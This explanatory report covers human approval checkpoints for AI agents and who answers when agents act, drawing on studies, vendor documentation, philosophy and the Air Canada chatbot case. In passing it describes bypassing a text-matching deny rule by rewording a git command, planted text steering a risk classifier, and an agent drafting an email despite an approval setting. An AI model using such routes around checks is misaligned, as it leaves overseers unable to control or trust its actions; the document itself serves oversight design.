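# Human approval of AI agents' actions, and who answers when agents act on their own

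## AI agents, approval and accountability: the basic ideas

An AI agent is software that uses a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it) to choose and carry out steps toward a goal someone has given it. It works through tools, which are ordinary programs that search files, run commands, send messages or make payments. Most organisations that use agents keep people in control with approval checkpoints, where the agent's work cannot continue, or cannot take effect, until a person agrees. The usual checkpoints are limits on access, review of the agent's plan, approval of single actions and sign-off on finished work. When something goes wrong, these organisations mostly apply their existing rules for computer systems, under which every system has an owner and anyone who misuses it is accountable for the misuse. Those rules predate agents, and people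 disagree about how well they fit software that chooses its own steps.

### How an agent works

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as a system that works in a loop of three steps. The agent plans how to make progress on the task, acts with the tools it has, and observes the outcome, then starts again. Gathering information is part of the same loop, since reading a file or searching the web is also an action. A system without the loop is not an agent under this definition, even if its model is very capable.

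The model plans, but by itself it only produces text. Software around it, which engineers call the harness, turns that text into actions and returns the results in a form the model can read. A deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, can also build an approval checkpoint into the harness, because the harness can hold back an action before it reaches the outside world.

Suppose a programmer wants to free up space on a server. A chatbot might suggest a command that deletes old log files. Nothing happens until the programmer reads the command and runs it, and if the wrong files disappear, the programmer deleted them, perhaps on bad advice. An agent given the same request lists the folders, picks a large one, issues the delete command, gets a permissions error, works around it and tries again. The programmer asked for space but did not choose the folder, the command or the second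 attempt, and may never have seen any of them.

Reid and colleagues use words like "plan" and "choose" for patterns of behaviour, meaning outputs that would look like planning if a person had produced them. They don't claim that the machine has understanding, intent or moral agency. To begin asking who answers for the step, it is enough to know that the model produced it while running and that no person selected it.

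### What accountability means

In everyday use, "accountable" is mostly a term of praise. Mark Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* calls this sense accountability as a virtue. It distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, which is an arrangement in which someone can call an actor to account. The second sense is the relevant one when an agent has done damage.

Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, had set out the mechanism in detail for a different purpose, the study of European Union institutions. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, which may be a person or an organisation, and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

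Scholars dispute whether the last part, consequences, belongs in the definition. Some would say that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes consequences because he thinks the possibility of a sanction, even if no one imposes it, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen get people redress without any formal power to punish. The consequences can be a fine or a ruined reputation, and they need not come from the forum. For example, an audit office may expose waste and leave it to parliament to act.

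Two of his distinctions apply directly to AI agents. Transparency helps accountability but does not amount to it, so a complete log of an agent's actions does not hold anyone accountable until a particular body examines it and can demand an explanation from someone. Accountability is also narrower than control, which includes anything that directs conduct in advance, such as orders, incentives and rules. Accountability concerns conduct after the fact, although people who expect questions later tend to behave differently now. In these terms, an approval checkpoint is a form of control. It can also serve accountability because it leaves a record of who agreed, but that person may not have understood what they were agreeing to.

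As the actor, an AI agent could explain itself on request and answer a forum's further questions, but it is hard to impose consequences on it. Reid and colleagues point out that agents' identities are transient and that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to agents. They conclude that each agent needs an identifiable party who answers for its actions, for the business process it carries out and for the limits on it, much as managers answer for their staff. This recommendation leaves open who that party should be.

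Accountability is easily confused with moral responsibility and legal liability, partly because the vocabulary is unstable. Bovens notes that languages including French, Spanish and Japanese have no exact equivalent of the English word. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or credit for an outcome, which on most accounts depends on what they knew and what they could control. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. The law sometimes imposes it on parties who did nothing wrong, such as an employer who must pay for damage an employee caused at work.

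Liability, accountability and blame can fall on different parties in a single case. If an agent deletes a customer's records overnight, the company may owe the customer compensation even if every employee behaved sensibly. The head of operations may have to explain the loss to the board despite being asleep when it happened. A programmer who noticed a warning the week before and ignored it may deserve blame, even if no court or board ever learns of it.

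Even without agents, it can be hard to say who should appear before the forum. Decisions in large organisations pass through many people and committees, so outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what. Bovens discusses this as the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, the person at the top, any member as a representative of the rest, or each individual according to their own contribution. He considers the last option the most morally adequate because it keeps the penalty in proportion to what the person did. Courts often prefer to deal with the organisation because they then don't have to identify the individuals. Agents seem likely to make the individual approach even harder, because the most important contribution may not have come from a person.

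### The structure organisations already had

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides a good written record of the older rules in the 2020 revision of its catalogue of security and privacy controls. Federal rules make the catalogue the baseline for government information systems, according to the US Department of Education's *Configuration Management Standards* (2025). The department applies its own standards to contractors and ordinary system users as well as employees. The catalogue is American, but most large organisations follow similar rules.

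Organisations keep an inventory of their system components. One of the catalogue's optional additions has them record, by name, position or role, the individuals who are "responsible and accountable for administering those components". The organisation then knows whom to contact if a component is the source of a breach or has to be recalled. The system owner, the person or unit that answers for a system's purpose, access and faults, is also among those who approve requests for administrator rights.

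Personal accounts tie activity to people. NIST requires organisations to identify each user uniquely and to associate that identity with "processes acting on behalf of those users", so a program that runs under an employee's account can be traced to that employee. Shared accounts weaken this link, and NIST warns of the lack of accountability that comes with them. The rule about processes predates the current wave of agents, but its wording is unchanged in the May 2026 version of NIST's catalogue. That version is reproduced in *Identification and Authentication*, published by FedRAMP, the US programme that vets cloud services for federal use.

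Rules on misuse build on the accounts. Organisations grant people and processes only the access their tasks need, log the use of powerful functions and watch for unusual activity. According to NIST, misuse may come from authorised users, intentionally or by accident, or from outsiders who have taken over an account, and unusual activity may point to "rogue behavior by individuals or an attack in progress". An agent that goes beyond what an honest user asked for, with no intruder involved, does not fit easily into either category.

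Separation of duties divides sensitive work among different people, so that abuse requires collusion. For instance, the staff who administer access should not also audit it. Change approval applies a related idea to the systems themselves. Someone proposes a change, others analyse its likely effects, and a board or designated official approves or rejects it before it is implemented. The organisation records the decision.

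All of these rules take for granted that a person chose the act, though the assumption is mostly implicit and takes a different form in each:

- Ownership assumes that people decided what the system does, so that its owner can find out and explain it.
- Personal accounts assume that a process does what its user started it to do.
- Misuse rules assume that behind a harmful act there is someone who meant it or who slipped.
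- Separation of duties assumes that the parties make up their own minds. Reid and colleagues observe that many copies of one agent can share an identical flaw, which has no real parallel among independently minded employees.
- Change approval assumes that someone decided to propose the change, and that changes arrive slowly enough for others to consider them.

Ordinary software sometimes strained these assumptions too. A scheduled script may delete files with nobody watching, but a programmer wrote the delete instruction, someone chose the schedule, and an investigator can find both. When an agent deletes files, the investigator may find that a user made a general request, an administrator granted broad access, and neither of them chose the specific deletion.

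### Five levels of autonomy

How much a person chooses varies a good deal from one agent to another. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. They sort agents into five levels by the role left to the user:

- **Operator (level 1):** the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
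- **Collaborator (level 2):** user and agent share the planning and the tasks, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
- **Consultant (level 3):** the agent leads and asks for advice, while the user can give feedback or pause it but may have no means of taking over.
- **Approver (level 4):** the agent turns to the user only when it cannot proceed alone, for example because it needs a password or sign-off on a consequential action.
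- **Observer (level 5):** the agent makes every decision, and the user can only read its activity logs or press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision and isn't fixed by its capability. A very capable agent can still run at a low level if it has to consult its user before each action. To illustrate this, they describe how one imaginary agent, with the same model and tools, would handle a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI at each level. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan that the user rewrites, and the two divide up the reading and analysis. At level 4, the user sees the plan but has no say in it, and the agent picks its own datasets and comes back only for things such as login details or approval of the report's format. These examples are sketches rather than experiments, but they do support the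 claim.

In Feng and colleagues' framework, a "user" is whoever makes the initial request, and that can be another AI agent. A level 4 agent may therefore get approval from another agent without any person approving anything. Feng and colleagues also list as an open question how to keep human approval from becoming a rubber stamp. They recommend level 1 for high-stakes work partly because a lack of user involvement there can easily lead to accountability concerns and legal consequences.

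### The question for the old structure

Suppose that, in the earlier example of the programmer who wanted more space on the server, the agent deleted a folder the company needed. The account log names the programmer, because the agent ran under that account. The inventory lists the system owner, who may not have known that an agent was working there. If there was a checkpoint, somebody clicked "approve", perhaps on a plan that didn't mention the folder. Somebody else decided how much the agent could do without asking, and the company that developed the agent shaped how it reacts to error messages. Each of these people or companies made a choice that contributed to the deletion, but none of them chose to delete that folder. If the agent chose the step, it is unclear which of them the old structure would hold accountable.

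## How the checkpoints work: read-only access, plan review, action approval and release approval

What a forum can fairly ask of the person who clicked "approve" depends on what that person saw and what they could have stopped. The four usual checkpoints differ on both points, and the strength of each can vary from product to product.

Much of the difference comes from where the limit is placed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes an agent's model from its harness and from the environment it acts on, such as a database or an email service. If the agent's database account has no right to delete, the database rejects every delete command, whatever the model produces. A rule in the harness can also stop the command if the harness recognises it as a deletion. A written instruction to the model, such as "never delete anything without asking", makes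 a deletion less likely but can't prevent one. Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code, likewise tells users that the software enforces permission rules and that instructions to the model don't change what the software allows.

Suppose a retailer asks an agent to delete the records of people who stopped being customers at least five years ago from its live database. The agent selects everyone with no order in the past five years, which gives 12,000 records. About 300 of these people (2.5%) are still customers because they pay monthly for a repair contract, but those payments are in a separate billing table that the agent did not check. The deletion commands are valid, so no error message will reveal the mistake.

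### Read-only access

An agent with read-only access can view data or systems but cannot change them. The limit takes effect when the agent attempts a change. In the strongest version, the connected system checks whether the agent's account has write permission and returns an error because it doesn't, without a person having to see the attempt.

Operations agents, which investigate faults in a company's cloud systems, often start with read-only access. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes how one of them gets its permissions. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) The agent has its own identity in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and has no permissions until someone assigns resources to it. Whoever sets it up picks one of two permission levels. A Reader agent can view resources, logs and measurements, and a Privileged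 agent can also change things. If a Reader agent needs to restart a service, it has to ask an administrator, who can in effect approve the action by lending the agent their own permissions for that one operation.

Even the Reader level isn't purely read-only, because every agent gets a role that can close monitoring alerts and change monitoring settings across the customer's whole subscription.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, takes a similar approach with its operations agent. AWS advises customers to limit the agent to read-only permissions. Changes need extra permissions. Since June 2026, AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* has supplied these for changes that an operator approves. Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, an account of a practitioner's test in August 2026, reports that the role for changes was not configured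 by default. After the tester set it up, every write still needed an operator's approval.

Read-only access stops the agent from deleting customer records, but it doesn't fix the faulty rule. The agent can still give an employee a list of 12,000 names. If the employee then deletes those records by hand, the 300 contract holders are still lost, and the log shows the employee's name. Read-only access also doesn't limit what happens to the data after the agent has read it. An agent that can read customer addresses and send email can leak the addresses without changing any records.

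The read-only limit is less dependable when the agent's software has to work out from a command's text whether it only reads than when a database checks the account's permissions. Claude Code runs a built-in list of reading commands without asking, including ones that list and search files. But `find`, which searches for files, can also delete them when used with a particular option, so Anthropic has to treat that form differently. Claude Code always asks before running a command of more than 10,000 characters, because the command is too long for the software to analyse.

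### Plan review

Plan review happens after the agent proposes its steps and before it starts on them. The reviewer usually sees a short list in ordinary language. The agent's software can block all changes until someone approves the plan, and it can restrict who may approve it.

In Microsoft's worked example for its operations agent, a first-line support engineer asks the agent to fix an invalid connection setting, and the agent drafts a plan to correct the setting and restart the application. The engineer's role doesn't allow them to approve the plan, so it goes to an administrator. After the administrator approves it, the agent carries out both steps under its own account. This preserves organisations' existing separation of duties.

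The guarantee gets weaker after approval. Unless the agent's permissions are limited to the approved steps, only the model's tendency to follow its plan keeps it to them. AWS has partly reduced this risk for its operations agent. In Classmethod's test, the agent's permissions shrank at run time to the operations the operator had approved. AWS's *Document history* also lists instructions, added in December 2026, for running a repair plan one stage at a time, stopping it partway and rolling back changes.

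A plan for the customer records might be to find inactive customers, back up their records, delete them in batches and report the total. Someone who approves this plan hasn't decided whether customers with repair contracts count as inactive, because the plan doesn't define "inactive". If it did, a reviewer who knows the billing system might spot a mistake in the definition within seconds, before the agent deletes anything. But the plan may not include a count or a sample of the records, because the agent may write the plan before running the search.

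Some users write the plan together with the agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced programmers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The programmers split large tasks into small pieces, questioned the agent about its design choices and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves to show what they meant. They did this partly so that they would have less to review and fix later.

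Participants found it hard to judge how much detail a plan needed. One would specify the programming language even though it seemed obvious, while others found that an agent had overlooked an unwritten constraint. A colleague might ask what counts as an inactive customer, for example, but an agent might decide without asking.

Several participants also used the plan to judge the finished work. If the plan looked good, they tended to assume that the agent had followed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues treat this as a practical shortcut by people with too much to review. That seems fair, but it means that people can approve the plan and then accept the work without checking it separately.

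### Action approval

With action approval, the agent's software pauses just before a particular step and asks a person to approve it. A typical prompt in Claude Code shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command and a choice of answers. The user can allow the command once, allow it and similar commands from now on, hand further decisions to an automated reviewer, or refuse. The agent normally stops after a refusal, but if the user adds a reason, it takes the reason into account and continues.

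Azure SRE Agent's approval prompts are closer to recommendations. In Microsoft's example, the agent reports that an application is slow because of high memory use, proposes restarting it and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. Only an administrator can use the "Approve" and "Deny" buttons below the message.

The right approver may not be at a keyboard when the agent stops. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of its guidance for companies that build agents, sets out how to handle this:

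1. The workflow pauses and issues a token, a code that identifies the waiting action.
2. The token goes to an approval application, which shows the request to a reviewer.
3. The reviewer decides, and the application sends the token back marked as a success or a failure.
4. The workflow carries on or stops. If nobody has answered in time, it passes the request to someone else or falls back on a safe default, usually to block the action.

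AWS recommends that companies log who decided, when, and on what operation. It also recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the likely consequences, because a bare description of the proposed action turns review into a formality. Providing this context is probably the most important part of the guidance for accountability. A log that records only a name and a click shows who approved the action, but gives anyone holding that person to account little basis for asking whether the approval was justified.

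Action approval covers only the kinds of action that someone chose to include. In Azure SRE Agent, the approval buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send emails, post messages to Microsoft Teams and query outside data sources without approval, unless the deployer adds separate controls. An administrator who expects the agent to ask first could easily miss this.

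In the customer-records example, the reviewer sees a command to delete the records of customers whose last order was more than five years ago. The condition is exact, so a reviewer who knows about the repair contracts can see the mistake, but to anyone else the command looks right. A better prompt would also give the number of records and show a sample, although a small sample doesn't help much with an error this infrequent. If 2.5% of the selected records are wrong, a random sample of 20 has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.975²⁰) of including at least one of them. A sample of 100 would raise that to about 92%, but few people will read 100 records before approving a command, and they would still have to recognise a contract holder among them.

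The agent might also delete the records in batches of 500. The reviewer then gets 24 nearly identical prompts, each including about a dozen contract holders, and will be tempted to stop reading after the first few.

### Allow, ask and deny rules

To avoid an approval prompt for every command, deployers and users write rules in advance. An allow rule lets a type of action go ahead without a prompt, an ask rule requires one, and a deny rule blocks the action. When two rules match the same action, the outcome depends on which one the software applies first.

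Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, even if a later rule is more specific. Docker's *Permissions*, which covers the company's agent tool, puts allow rules before ask rules, with deny rules still first. Suppose the retailer sets an ask rule for all deletions and an allow rule for deletions in its test database. Under Claude Code's order, the agent has to ask before deleting test data, while under Docker's it doesn't. Docker's order is more convenient here, but someone who moved a set of rules from Claude Code to Docker could lose some checkpoints without noticing.

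Deny rules are the firmest of the three. According to Anthropic, they apply in every mode of Claude Code, including the one that otherwise skips permission prompts. But they work mostly by matching the text of a command, so a rule that blocks commands starting with `git push`, which sends code to a shared repository, doesn't match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic warns that a rule like this is not a security boundary and recommends sandboxing where a restriction has to hold. Sandboxing limits the files and networks a program can reach, however the command is worded.

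A standing permission is an allow rule that someone creates while answering a prompt. In Claude Code, a user who picks "Yes, and don't ask again" for a command saves a rule that normally applies to all later sessions in that repository. Approval for editing files lasts only until the session ends. The software offers the lasting option only if the prompt can show everything that option would permit, which keeps people from agreeing to things they haven't seen.

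AWS calls these permissions "persistent trust grants" and accepts them for routine work. It notes that a person then decides once, when giving the grant, instead of before each action, so it recommends that each grant cover one specific command, form of input or resource, and that someone be able to inspect and revoke it. It also recommends that high-risk actions either not qualify or need fresh confirmation at set intervals. It advises against wildcard grants, which approve every future operation of a given type.

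If the retailer's reviewer picks "don't ask again" at the third batch, the remaining 21 go through without another prompt. If the permission covers all deletions from the customer table, it will also cover next year's clean-up, when the agent may use a worse rule. The log will correctly record that a person authorised the deletions, although that person had only this year's batches in mind. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites research in which people's permission decisions often depended on context, which is hard to write into a rule beforehand.

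### Whether the prompt is what it seems

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined how well users can set such limits themselves. They reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from academic papers, and tried out five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026.

Michael and Roesner sorted the 21 proposals partly by what enforces a permission. The categories range from relying on the model's best efforts, through checks by another model and checks by fixed code, to having the user decide each case. Twelve proposals had what they call deterministic enforcement, meaning that fixed code or a person decides, without any model's judgement. Only three of those twelve relied on asking the user. Many proposals also tried to spare users effort or to state permissions in a mathematically precise form, but none achieved both along with deterministic enforcement.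 Only six proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

The commercial agents leaned much more heavily on prompts. Claude, Claude Cowork (an agent that works with files on the user's computer), ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode and OpenAI's programming agent Codex all asked the user at least some of the time. Where they didn't ask, users often had little control over what happened instead:

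- **ChatGPT's agent mode**, which works through a remote browser, offered no way to set permissions for that browser. It freely opened Gmail, which needed permission in the ordinary chat mode.
- **Claude** had a "Needs approval" setting, but with that setting on it once created an email draft without asking. A technical log marked the step as not requiring approval.
- **Claude Cowork** gave users no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder permanently once they had granted it.
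- **Codex** had an automated reviewer that was off by default and easy to turn off again, but users could switch it on only for the whole session and not for particular tools.

The Claude case matters most for accountability because the user had chosen a setting that was supposed to require a human decision, and would reasonably have believed that it did. A single draft email is harmless, and the products change quickly. Michael and Roesner could also only observe these closed products from outside, so their test shows that this can happen but not how often. Still, anyone who wants to hold a user responsible for an approval should first check that the software asked for it.

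### Release approval

Release approval comes after the agent has finished its work but before the work goes live. It is most familiar from programming. To change a shared body of code, a programmer or agent opens a pull request, a proposal that shows every altered line. Other people comment on it, automated tests run, and someone with the right permissions merges it. The code platform enforces those permissions, not the agent's own software.

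GitHub, the largest such platform, applies this procedure to its agent Copilot. In repositories that require approvals, a programmer who asks Copilot for a change can't count their own approval of it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* explains that this keeps the review independent. Otherwise, one person could have an agent write code and then approve it as if a colleague had written it.

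GitHub also requires an earlier approval. Many repositories run automated workflows on new code, for instance to test it, and these workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub doesn't run them on Copilot's changes until a person has looked at the changes and clicked a button. Otherwise the agent's code could do damage during testing, before the review meant to catch it.

Both safeguards are defaults, and GitHub has loosened them in 2026. In March, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced that administrators could let the workflows run without approval, because waiting for it slowed the work down. In September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced a setting, off by default, that lets a Copilot review count towards the required approvals. A repository's rule that every change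 needs approval therefore no longer guarantees that a person approved it.

A reviewer at this stage sees the result and perhaps a summary of how the agent got there, but usually not which files it read, what it sent elsewhere or what it tried and abandoned. Even the result can be hard to judge. Participants in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study found code harder to follow when they hadn't written it, and one spent quite some time working out how to change a font size. After each correction they requested, they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had altered something else. Many treated passing tests as evidence that the code was correct, though some of them recognised that this depends on the quality of the tests. In at least one case, the agent had run the tests itself.

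The customer records go through a release stage only if somebody builds one. If the agent deletes directly from the live database, a later sign-off comes too late to prevent the deletions. The retailer could have the agent work on a copy, or mark records for deletion and leave them in place until someone approves the final step. The reviewer could then compare the marked records with the billing table and find 300 paying customers among them. This is probably the best chance of catching the error, because all its effects are visible at once and still reversible. But somebody has to think of making the comparison, and the error happened because the agent didn't make it.

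### Matching the checkpoint to the risk

Few organisations would want all four checkpoints on everything. AWS argues that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals, while sending none leaves the agent's autonomy without limits. Its guidance grades actions by risk. Reads go ahead freely, low-risk writes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need something stricter. For the retailer, the grading might look like this:

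| Step | Type of action | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Search for inactive customers | Read | None |
| Mark records for deletion | Low-risk write | One reviewer |
| Delete the marked records | Deletion | Stricter, such as two reviewers |
| Email the people affected | Message to outsiders | Stricter, such as two reviewers |

AWS lets each company's policy define the stricter tier, which can require several reviewers, confirmation through a separate channel, or still only one reviewer. The grade can also depend on circumstances such as the time of day, where the request came from and how often the agent has made it. AWS recommends using fixed rules for the final classification rather than a language model that has read the same material as the agent. Someone could plant text in that material that makes the model classify a dangerous action as low-risk.

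The type of action is only a rough guide to how bad a mistake would be. Deleting a record that has a tested backup is less serious than sending a confidential email, which can't be undone. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they answer permission requests. People were generally comfortable with limited, low-risk access but stricter about destructive actions, sensitive data and anything outside the task. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts make clear whether an action is reversible, and that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. In the retailer's case, deleting the 300 contract holders would be allowed but unintended. A second reviewer who sees the same condition and also doesn't know about the billing table would add very little.

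Microsoft suggests a different way to relax the checkpoints, based on experience with the particular agent. It advises customers to keep Azure SRE Agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then let it act alone in situations where they consistently approve its proposals. The advice is practical, but it depends on reviewers having actually judged the proposals, because someone who approves everything without reading it produces the same consistent record. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue.

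Microsoft's defaults don't fully match its advice either, so a customer who leaves the settings alone may get less review than Microsoft recommends. The agent-wide setting is Review, but it applies only to jobs that have no mode set. New incident response plans and scheduled tasks start in Autonomous mode, even though Microsoft recommends Review for incidents in live systems.

### How common these limits are

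The most cited figures come from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. They interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. They found that 68% of agents run at most 10 steps before a person intervenes.

Only 86 of the 306 responses concerned agents in production or pilot use, and 60 of those answered the question about steps, so the 68% figure represents about 41 agents. For 47%, the limit was under five steps. The paper gives the main threshold as "at most 10" in the abstract but "fewer than 10" in the results. Respondents came largely through the researchers' professional networks, events and an online course, and Pan and colleagues advise against reading the numbers as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. The data are from April to November 2025, so they describe agents that are now at least one generation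 old.

A person who steps in after eight steps may be approving something, correcting it or answering a question, so the 68% is not the share of agents with approval checkpoints. The interviews give more detail on those checkpoints. One team's operations agent could only read, and it wrote bug reports for engineers to act on. At another company, the agent recommended a fix and an engineer carried it out. Three teams whose agents could make changes tested them in an isolated environment first. Some agents that dealt with outside customers needed human approval at critical steps. In 16 of the 20 cases, the team set the sequence of tasks in advance and the agent completed each one.

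Teams mostly adopted these limits to make their agents reliable, and security was often a by-product. That could be a problem for read-only agents in particular, because a ban on writing does not protect confidential data, which 69% of deployed agents in the survey retrieved.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found four forms of oversight among individual programmers: limits set in advance, joint planning, live monitoring and later review. The limits varied a lot from person to person. One participant kept adding to a list of things the agent must never delete, another used the default settings and hadn't looked into the alternatives, and a third worked with an agent that a different team had configured. The third participant was the person closest to the agent's work but didn't know exactly what its limits were.

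Participants discussed later review more than any other form, and how thoroughly they reviewed depended on the stakes. One programmer read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

Most participants never deliberately followed the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked at it mostly skimmed. Participants noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. When they found a mistake midway, their attempts to correct the agent often failed, and one participant preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. The researchers suspect that people monitored so little because they gave their agents small, quick tasks and could check the result. If so, monitoring this little may work badly on longer tasks, where a quick glance at the result is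 more likely to miss a subtle mistake.

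## The view that existing accountability carries over

Suppose the retailer's agent deletes the 300 contract holders from its live database without anyone approving the command. People who think existing accountability carries over would say that the missing approval changes very little. The retailer chose to run the agent, gave it access to the database and stood to gain from its work, so the retailer answers for the loss. Inside the company, the system owner has to explain why the agent was there, what it could reach and who was watching it. Similarly, a company can't excuse a boiler explosion on the grounds that no employee intended it.

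People who hold this view argue that accountability never depended on a person choosing what happened. Organisations already answer for employees who misjudge things, machines that fail and procedures that nobody has looked at for years. Supporters can therefore accept that agents are complex or unpredictable, and that no person chose the deletion.

### Whether agents need new management

In 2025, the management journal MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed that "Holding agentic AI accountable for its decisions and actions requires new management approaches." According to the journal's *Agentic AI at Scale*, 69% agreed or strongly agreed and 25% disagreed. Some of those who disagreed warned of "AI exceptionalism", fearing that treating AI as a special case would distract from holding people and organisations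 accountable.

Ben Dias, chief AI scientist at IAG, argued that managers already delegate to people whose decisions they can't fully predict or control, and remain accountable because they set boundaries, check results and monitor where necessary. He would treat an agent as another member of the team. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai compared agents to nuclear power, aviation and algorithmic trading, which are also fast, complex and opaque. He wrote that governance starts with naming one accountable person rather than with a framework, and suspected that calls for new oversight models are often a way to avoid doing so.

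The majority mostly pointed to speed, scale and opacity. David Hardoon of Standard Chartered Bank said that management models built for systems running at a human pace can miss errors in an agent's behaviour, and he wanted automated monitoring. Jai Ganesh of Harman International wanted companies to define which decisions an agent may take and when it must refer a matter to a person. Employees have such limits too, but theirs are mostly unwritten and depend on judgement. Yan Chow of Automation Anywhere said that it is very hard to prove what caused a harm and who was at fault when systems are complex and opaque.

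Not all of these reasons count against the view that accountability carries over. Someone can want automated monitoring and written limits for agents and still think the system owner answers for them. Hardoon and Ganesh were discussing how to supervise an agent, and only Chow's point makes it harder to say who should answer. The 69% therefore can't be read as a majority for new accountability rules. It also comes from an invited panel, not from the survey of 1,221 executives that the same project ran that spring.

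Dias's comparison has a weakness. A manager can usually count on an employee wanting to keep the job, but, as Reid and colleagues pointed out, dismissal doesn't deter an agent. Dias could answer that this difference affects how closely the manager should watch the agent, and that the manager is accountable either way.

### Responsibility for what one sets in motion

Several philosophers defend a similar conclusion about moral responsibility. They are replying to the claim that autonomous machines create responsibility gaps, in which someone suffers harm but no person meets the usual conditions for being responsible. They can't rely on the legal arguments alone, because the law can hold people liable even when they did nothing wrong.

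Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that a military commander can have control over deaths caused by a weapon that chooses its own targets, even without controlling the steps in between, if those deaths depend reliably enough on whether the commander deploys the weapon. The argument for a responsibility gap is that when such a weapon kills people it shouldn't, the commander had no control over those deaths. Himmelreich thinks this standard of control is too strict. Commanders don't steer every decision of their human soldiers either, but what the soldiers do can still depend on the orders they get.

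On this account, whoever decided to run the retailer's agent may well have had control over the deletion. Blame also requires knowledge, so control alone doesn't make them blameworthy. Himmelreich's argument removes one obstacle to holding people responsible, but it doesn't show that somebody is to blame in every case.

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm grants that a self-driving car or a military robot can have a limited kind of agency. But he argues that such a machine acts in collaboration with people, under their supervision and authority, so responsibility lies with those people. To identify them, he asks who supervises the machine, who can start it, take over from it or stop it, who is well placed to monitor what it does, and who understands at least roughly how it works. The answers may point to different people. The passenger in a self-driving car picks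 the destination, but the manufacturer may collect data from the whole fleet and change the software overnight.

Daniel Tigard goes furthest in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that holding someone responsible covers several practices, including judging their character, demanding their reasons and imposing sanctions. If one doesn't fit a case, another may. After the deletion, the retailer could demand reasons from the administrator who granted access and also correct the agent, which Tigard is open to counting as a responsibility practice too. This makes it easy to find some fitting response to almost any harm. But correcting the software would be a weaker result if it were the only fitting response, because the people who lost their records may want to know which person let them down.

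### What the law already provides

The best-known legal case was over a very small sum. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same site that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, but the airline refused to pay the difference in fare.

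In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and the airline was responsible for all the information there. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

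Rivers applied the ordinary legal test of whether a company took reasonable care to ensure that what it told customers was accurate, and he found that Air Canada hadn't done so with its chatbot. His reasoning didn't depend on whether an employee had reviewed the answer. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental development of law that had previously focused on pre-programmed tools.

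The decision has limited authority, since a small-claims tribunal doesn't bind the courts. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told fellow law scholars that the decision was low-level and analysed the problem rather superficially. The facts were also easier than those of many agent cases, because the airline had a written policy that showed the chatbot's answer was wrong. The retailer, by contrast, never wrote down what counts as an inactive customer.

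American contract law addressed transactions that no person reviews much earlier. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that start or answer transactions without a person reviewing each one. Two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or looked at the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 likewise stops people from challenging a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

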